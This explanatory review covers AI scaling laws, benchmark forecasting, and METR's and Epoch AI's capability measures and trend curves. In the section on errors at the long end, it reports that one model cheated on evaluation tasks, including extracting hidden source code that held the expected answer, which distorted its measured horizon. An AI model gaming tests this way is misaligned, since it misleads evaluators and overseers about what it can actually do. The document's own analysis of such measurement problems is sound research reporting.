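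### The scaling paradox

Under the corrected formula, increasing compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP lowers the loss from 1.88 to 1.84, about 2.4 percent. The (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the right next token rises from 15.3 to 16.0 percent. A perfect predictor would reach only 16.2 percent.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that scaling up AI models has been a huge success, but argues that the scaling laws behind it show extremely poor returns. Under the 2020 laws he discusses, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. He thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from curves like this, which look impressive because both axes are logarithmic. He compares scaling to repeatedly making an algorithm a few times faster when its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and says computer scientists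 would not call that great progress.

The million-fold figure is the compute needed to halve the whole loss under the 2020 laws, which assume no minimum loss. Hoffmann's formula includes a minimum that is more than half the present loss, so the whole loss can never halve. Halving the part above that minimum takes only 50 to 90 times as much compute, depending on whose values one uses for the formula. The returns don't look good in either case. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord summed up his view that steady gains come from exponentially growing inputs, which can't grow forever.

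The main reply is that loss is a poor measure of what people get for their money. It averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are either easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, or impossible, such as a stranger's name. The few tokens that matter most to an argument barely affect the average. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 1.3 percent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Some problems may also be solvable only above a certain threshold of compute. The post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* imagines a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem where a $100 query fails, though its author was discussing compute at run time and was unsure whether such thresholds exist.

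This reply answers Ord but creates a problem for forecasters. If a tiny fall in loss can hide a large gain in ability, nobody can infer the gain from the loss curve, however smooth it is. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The ranking correlated only weakly with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

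Patel and colleagues then had each model read expert solutions and measured how well it predicted each token, giving more weight to, for example, rare tokens or places where the model was unsure. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests that weren't used to choose the combination. Much of the information that generic loss averages away can therefore still be measured. But comparing models from different companies is harder than following one recipe as it is scaled up, so the 0.36 doesn't mean that loss is equally uninformative within a single family.

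### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The gap between loss and ability first drew wide attention through a dispute over emergence. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models all scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent, which implied that forecasters could not use the scores of small models to predict what a larger one could do.

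Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1 percent of such problems. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent per step it solves 60 percent. Accuracy per step improves smoothly, but the share of problems solved stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

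Researchers now accept parts of both accounts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, while on other tasks the jump persists. Other work has found that some jumps begin when a model's loss falls below a particular level. The 2023 argument helps forecasters because a finer measure can reveal progress before the score moves. But a finer measure doesn't make the score itself smoother, and people who need a working program or a valid proof care about finished answers.

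### Predicting scores

Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of 46 well-known tasks to find out how common irregular behaviour is. The study had reported that scores follow a simple curve as a function of the loss. They sorted the tasks by the pattern in their data and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy to use or showed no trend.

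Even the smooth cases depended on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text and could reverse which one seemed to improve a model's conversational question-answering sooner by measuring loss on program code instead of web text. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and three followed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a smooth trend.

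These results come from fairly small models, which may not reveal trends that appear over a wider range of loss. One of the failures was a test of yes-or-no questions, on which scores showed no trend in a study that covered only a narrow range. A trend appeared in another study that covered a wider one. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may remove some of the irregularities, and they claim only that scaling laws for scores are unreliable under current practice.

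Within months a team at Apple challenged that verdict. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether and predict accuracy from compute, because errors compound when one fitted curve feeds into another. Their formula is

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. It traces an S-shape, slow at first and slow again near 100 percent. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted scores on 12 tests for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error ranged from half a point on a science test to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

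Krajewski and colleagues had more favourable conditions than Lourie and colleagues. They kept the same recipe and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and they left every run that scored less than 5 points above chance out of the fit. Under those conditions, scores are predictable over almost three doublings.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such predictions hold. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models, and had partly and fully trained versions of each attempt 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems. They then tried to predict the result of the model trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, from models trained with progressively less. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if they included models with at least about a hundredth of the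 target's compute. If the model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, the forecasts needed models with at least about a thirtieth. Without models that large, the errors grew and the fitted values became unstable.

One of their methods looked much steadier. It predicts the success rate from the probability that a model assigns to reference solutions, and its fitted values held over about five orders of magnitude. But to use it on a future model, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability. The method's predictions for the most expensive model were also no more accurate overall than those of the other methods.

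In the Pythia study, the fitted curve for a single attempt at GSM8K levels off at a success rate of roughly 14 percent, however much compute one adds. Krajewski and colleagues' larger models used about as much compute as the largest Pythia model and, judging by their reported errors, scored somewhere near 58 percent. They were trained on a newer data mixture, one-tenth of which was mathematical reasoning. The 14 percent ceiling may hold for the Pythia models, but it would have been useless as a forecast of what language models in general could do with that much compute.

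Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for the same kind of drift across thousands of public models. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, then checked whether this boundary still held for models from the following months. It did on four of six tests, to within 2 percentage points in the share of models below it. On hard mathematics the boundary kept moving up, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. The researchers compared old and new models only at similar amounts of compute, so their result supports forecasts over time but does not test forecasts for larger models.

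Of the published forecasts of test scores, OpenAI's spans the largest increase in compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI added that performance on individual problems could worsen even as the average improved smoothly.

| Who made the prediction | What they predicted | Compute beyond the fitted runs | Doublings | Result |
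|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 tests | Up to 6.7 times | 2.7 | Off by 2 points on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Loss, language | 8 times | 3 | On the predicted curve |
| Videau and colleagues | Loss, language | About 10 times | 3.3 | Off by 0.7 or 5.2 percent, depending on the formula |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Success on GSM8K | About 100 times | 6.6 | Unreliable beyond this distance |
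| Uslu and colleagues | Loss, particle physics | Up to 113 times | 6.8 | Off by less than 1 percent |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Success on HumanEval | 1,000 times | 10 | Accurate on average |

Epoch AI's projection for 2030 covers ten doublings from the largest models of 2025. Only OpenAI's forecast went as far, and OpenAI was predicting results on one test and controlled every detail of the training. Outside forecasters have to use scores from different companies' products, which weren't built to one recipe and whose compute is often guessed. But they have less far to extrapolate as larger models appear. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has already cut the remaining increase from 1,000-fold to 200-fold.

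### Once a task has begun to improve

Epoch AI limits its predictions to benchmarks where models already show progress. It assumes that once progress is substantive, further scaling tends to improve performance predictably. This excludes many of the difficult cases that Lourie and colleagues collected, including tasks on which no model has beaten chance. Krajewski and colleagues got their accurate predictions partly by excluding the same kind of data.

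The assumption does not specify when a task will begin to improve, which matters most for abilities that no model yet has. It also does not specify how much progress counts as substantive or whether early progress will continue. Some of the scores that Lourie and colleagues examined rose before they fell. The rule will seem more reliable to a forecaster who looks back and picks only the tasks that kept improving than to one who has to choose tasks in advance.

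The third is the rate at which scores rise. A forecast can be right that a score will rise and badly wrong about how far. Suppose models score 10 percent on a test, and models with ten times the compute score 20 percent. Krajewski and colleagues' formula then gives 58 percent after a further thousandfold increase in compute. But if the second score was really 17 percent, the formula gives 45 percent, and if it was 23 percent, the formula gives 68 percent. An error of 3 points in either direction in one measurement therefore produces a 23-point range in the forecast, even assuming the formula is correct.

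### Extending the law to human-level AI

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss without benchmarks. It starts from the idea that a model could do much of a human expert's work if nobody could tell its scientific papers from the expert's. Reducible loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the true pattern of human text. The closer this loss gets to zero, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a human's. The forecaster picks a length at which the difference no longer matters, works out the corresponding loss, and uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it.

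Epoch AI turned this into a forecasting model with two main inputs besides the scaling law. The first is the length of text a human judge would need to read. An internal poll, anchored to the length of a typical scientific paper, gave an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The second is how many times slower a human judge is than an ideal one. Another poll put this at about 53, with a middle 70 percent range of 10 to 290. Epoch AI calls this slowdown perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

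At the middle of those ranges, a human needs 21,000 tokens and is 53 times slower than an ideal judge, so the ideal judge needs about 400. Each token supplies, on average, evidence equal to the reducible loss, so that loss has to fall to about 0.0055 for the ideal judge to reach nine-to-one odds in 400 tokens. Under Hoffmann's published formula, this takes around 10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of the time. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, it takes around 10³² FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Epoch AI built the forecast on the published values a year before Besiroglu helped to correct them. Even 10³² FLOP was seven orders of magnitude, or 23 doublings, beyond the largest training run of 2023.

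Epoch AI regards such figures as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper route to the same abilities than imitating human text. It therefore reduces the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths, which lowers 10³² to 10³⁰. The model combined these estimates with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, and gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Epoch AI says these are not its authors' overall views, and it calls the inputs to the compute estimate "highly speculative", partly because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to internet text rather than scientific papers.

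The estimate of the floor, *E*, may be the weakest point. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, over five times the reducible loss of 0.0055 that a model would have to reach. That far from the data, the experiments cannot show how closely a model with a given loss would match human text.

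## Measuring capability on a scale that can be extended

Test scores are closer than loss to what people want to know, but they stop at 100 percent. Forecasters can remove that ceiling by converting scores to odds, which have no upper limit. A score of 80 percent becomes odds of four to one, and 99 percent becomes 99 to one. This works only until a model solves every problem, and good odds on an easy test still can't be compared with poor odds on a hard one. To follow a trend over many doublings, forecasters need one scale for easy and hard tasks, so that they can switch to a new test when an old one becomes too easy.

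METR builds its scale from the time a person needs for each task. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from AI systems' scores on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) tests models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples the rules for converting data between two formats, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every attempt.

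Kwa and colleagues then timed over 800 attempts by skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Nearly half of the attempts at tasks longer than about a minute failed, and those times do not count. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

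Each AI system attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the system's chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

The fit finds two numbers for each system. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The steepness *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

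*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For 80 percent, this comes to *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated *h* at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds on 98 percent of one-minute tasks, 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 37 percent of 30-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80 percent success rate is limited to tasks about a tenth as long as *h*.

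A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if each task had a 50 percent chance of success.

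The last step is to plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or almost twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. At 80 percent success, the horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days. Other curves could also fit these points, as the next section discusses.

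### The faster trend since 2024

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The doubling time varies with the set of tasks as well as with the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Yearly growth, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
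| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over three years, the slowest rate multiplies the horizon by about 50 and the fastest by about 5,000.

The trend steepens on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks didn't create the acceleration, but they did make it look larger. On the enlarged set, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 95 percent intervals for the trend since 2023 still overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the new. (The long-run figure barely moved, partly because METR did not retest any model from before 2023.)

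The recent slope is also estimated from few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 when they first reported a possible acceleration, and they expressed low confidence in it. Later models make it more credible that progress sped up around 2024, as a later section discusses, but the 89-day figure is still much less certain than the 196-day figure.

A mistake in METR's fitting program also made the January estimates of growth slightly too high. The program penalised steep curves, which made *b* too small and raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. When METR corrected this in March 2026, those horizons fell by up to 20 percent, and the horizons of earlier models changed less. A fall of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day rate.

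By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the fast rate and about two years at the slow one. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was the last model on the chart before the November update, which added longer tasks. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

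### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The calculation works because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model and a newer one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and only the newer one was tested on a hard benchmark. The easy benchmark shows how far apart the two models are, and the hard one extends the scale upward. Epoch AI doesn't need to time people, so it can include benchmarks from many fields, and the index can keep rising as long as somebody keeps writing harder tests.

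The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is that the index is harder to interpret. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a gain of ten points is half the distance between those two models. A reader can't tell what a model could do from a forecast that it will reach 200 points. To make forecasts in terms of tasks, forecasters sometimes use the index to extend METR's time horizons, which brings back all the problems of measuring in human time.

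An index can still show a change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent over two months examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought the earlier pace might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

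### Whether each doubling is an equal step

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same height as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes they are, because it makes difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve and fitted it to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

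The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 to 300. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the new estimates did better than a strong version of METR's method on all twelve measures. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

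Despite this problem, another of their results partly supports the chart. Their model also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, they almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR estimates each horizon from a system's results on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. The published horizons therefore work well as ability scores even where they are poor estimates of a length of time. The flat stretch also probably doesn't explain the faster trend since 2024, although models were crossing it at about that time.

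The trend is exponential when measured in minutes, but the same results form a straight line when measured in units of ability, with a roughly constant gain each year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say which description is right, because AI capability has no interval scale, one where each unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Benchmarks and horizons measure something related to capability, but the same gain in score may reflect a larger gain in capability at some points than at others. If Lewis is right, such measures can rank models but cannot establish whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

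A forecaster might answer that hours are a good unit, because predicting when the horizon will reach a month requires only that the trend continue, not that every doubling be equally hard. But the forecaster then needs some reason to expect the line to stay straight when the difficulty of each doubling can change. Twelve past doublings are a reason, though not a strong one for tasks longer than any METR had tried. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty beyond 30 hours, where the original tasks stop. The curve could flatten again or become much steeper.

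### Errors at the long end

The best models' horizons also depend on the longest tasks, where the data is worst. METR had measured human times for only a handful of these tasks, and even measured times are rough. METR found that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Just as the top scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky, the tasks listed as longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR overestimated the most, which raises the horizons of the strongest models.

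METR tried several other reasonable ways to analyse Claude Opus 4.6, along with an artificial test of its standard method:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending the model solved every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Giving all models the same steepness *b* | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
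| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is correct, even though better results lower the 50 percent horizon. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the formula can account for that only by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50 percent point to a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50 percent horizon falls to nine hours, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

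The drop when the public tasks are excluded comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. METR took the result as an example of how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

Cheating caused a much larger spread a few months later. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. The lowest and highest values come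 from the same runs but are more than four and a half doublings apart.

METR considered none of the three robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, and based this partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible judgement, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement can't count as independent evidence for the trend.

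### Why the slope is more reliable than a single value

METR's main defence is that forecasters need the slope of the trend, which most of these errors affect less than they affect any one horizon. If the tasks happen to be too easy, every model gets a longer horizon and the line moves up, but its slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues say that the trend would still be informative even if every value were wrong by a factor of ten. At their doubling time of 207 days, such an error would move the predicted date of any milestone by a little under two years.

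An error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend. METR replies that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so such an error wouldn't change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so if METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one doubling would be spurious and the true doubling time would be about 8 percent longer.

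The defence is weaker for the trend since 2024, which covers only about six doublings. The same error would make that trend's true doubling time about 20 percent longer, or 107 days instead of 89. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has acknowledged that a systematic error in the unmeasured lengths of long tasks could give a false picture of the acceleration in 2025.

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. Their own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. One likely cause is that the benchmark's human times are guesses at how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. These guesses are especially low for the easiest problems, which makes early models' horizons too short and later progress look too fast. Differences in how people estimated task lengths may therefore account for much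 of the twofold difference in slope.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's figures apply to software and research tasks, and horizons in other fields can be very different. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR's follow-up study of other fields, used less robust data. It found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, which METR attributes partly to models perceiving images poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if screen-based work improved at the long-run rate, it would run three to four years behind software.

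METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which supports the idea that the growth rate carries over between fields better than the horizon length does. But in some fields longer tasks aren't harder for AI, so a horizon measures very little. The time humans needed hardly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

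Even within software, the figure depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues had AI systems and outside contractors fix a small number of problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12 hours of contractor work would take an engineer who knows the project roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

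OpenAI's internal data show a similar trend. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those numbers gives a 50 percent horizon of under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below METR's values for the best models of early 2026, but their growth implies a doubling time of roughly three and a half to five months, which is no slower than METR's long-run trend.

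This is a rough calculation from two ranges of task length. Naam's finding of slower growth at OpenAI covers June to October and uses an 80 percent success rate, so the different months or the stricter success rate may explain the discrepancy. Task length also leaves out a lot, including the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run its models.

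### What a one-month horizon would mean

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, or 167 hours, as the milestone to forecast. A new employee takes about a month to start being useful, so they reasoned that an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. They could not rule out that such a system would transform society, even at 50 percent reliability.

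Taken literally, a one-month horizon means that a system would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month, provided that the tasks have clear instructions and a computer can check the result. Its horizon at 80 percent success would be two to five working days, if the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons stays within the range seen so far. METR thinks that some tasks that are hard to check or where failure has serious consequences need a success rate of 98 percent or more before they are worth automating, and it doesn't have enough test tasks to measure horizons at that level. Doubling the horizon also wouldn't halve the human work involved, because even if people had to step in half as often, each failure would probably be more complicated to fix.

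A month-long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one bug reveals the next.

Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but every task behind METR's original trend is self-contained. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is some reason to expect the trend to carry over to real projects, but even the messier tasks didn't require a model to work with a colleague for weeks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of the open-ended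 tasks in the November update, which was to score philosophical arguments.

METR illustrates the difficulty with a three-year horizon, which could mean that an AI system can take a person's place on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. When METR raised the question in January 2026, none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person, so it had no data to decide between the two readings.

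## Choosing the shape of the curve

METR's straight-line forecasts assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. A curve that bends slightly upward, or one that levels off later, can fit the same data just as well. The choice hardly matters over the next few doublings, but over the next fifteen it can determine whether the event is predicted for this decade, the next or never.

### Four curves through the same points

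Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's results with four different trends for how AI ability changes with release date. As in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve makes ability accelerate, so doubling times shrink. A power law can bend either way, depending on the data, and an S-curve puts a ceiling on ability.

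All four fit the data about equally well, but they give very different dates for long horizons:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
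| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss chose a horizon of 125 years because the AI Futures Project links a horizon of about that length to the full automation of coding. That is about fifteen and a half doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5, while a one-month horizon is only five doublings beyond it. The three curves that keep rising reach a one-month horizon at dates within ten months of each other. They diverge over the remaining ten and a half doublings, which take 46 months on the straight line and 25 on the quadratic.

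Moss compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. This fairly tests how well a curve fills in a missing result among systems METR has already measured, but it is a weak test of how well the curve predicts future systems, which is what a forecaster needs. The fitted power law grew slightly faster than an exponential, and Moss found no support for a slower-than-exponential version. These results don't rule out the S-curve, which can stay almost straight throughout the data and bend only afterwards.

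Adding older models did not make the choice easier. In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four scores moved even closer together. The longer record also has a visible kink, which no single smooth curve follows well. Two straight lines that meet around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 may describe it better, although Moss did not fit them.

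The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as exact. How the required success rate is defined can matter as much as the shape of the curve. Moss distinguishes between an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80 percent chance on a task picked at random from those of that length. The second definition gives a much shorter horizon, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. On the straight line, switching from the first definition to the second delays the one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030, a bigger change than switching to any of the other rising curves. A statistician who works with METR got considerably longer 80 percent horizons from a similar model, and suspected that Moss's result partly reflects tasks whose human times are only estimates.

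### The argument for a plateau

The most direct challenge to the exponential came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that METR compared its exponential in detail only with a straight line in ordinary minutes and a hyperbola. METR had also tried an S-curve, but reported that its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

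*h* = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))

where *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Their turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They then offered a reason to expect such a curve. In their view, language models improved exponentially at first because developers used more data and larger models, until the cost became prohibitive. Training models to reason, which began with o1, then produced a second burst of growth. Their second model multiplies the two effects:

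horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A theorem in the paper describes the product of several S-curves whose turning points come at regular intervals. Before the first turning point, every curve grows exponentially, so the product grows at the sum of their rates. Each curve that passes its turning point soon stops contributing. With four equal curves, growth slows to three-quarters of its initial rate, then to half, then to a quarter, and it stops after the last turning point. An observer could therefore see years of rapid growth while the technologies behind it levelled off one after another.

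The plateau follows from the assumptions, because the product of a fixed number of curves with ceilings must also have a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is built into their model, and say the real question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. The theorem shows how a run of growth could end, but it describes growth that only slows, so it doesn't explain why METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2024. Growth in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up, because the model's reasoning factor starts at one and has no effect until reasoning models appear.

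The single S-curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. METR records horizons in minutes, so these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it looks, because both errors were measured on the same 15 points used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two.

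Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of two minutes is less than 2 percent of o3's horizon of 110 minutes, but it is 60 times GPT-2's horizon of two seconds. Measured in minutes, the two errors count equally, so the last few models almost entirely determine the score. Under METR's method, an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Judging both curves by errors in minutes therefore favours the S-curve.

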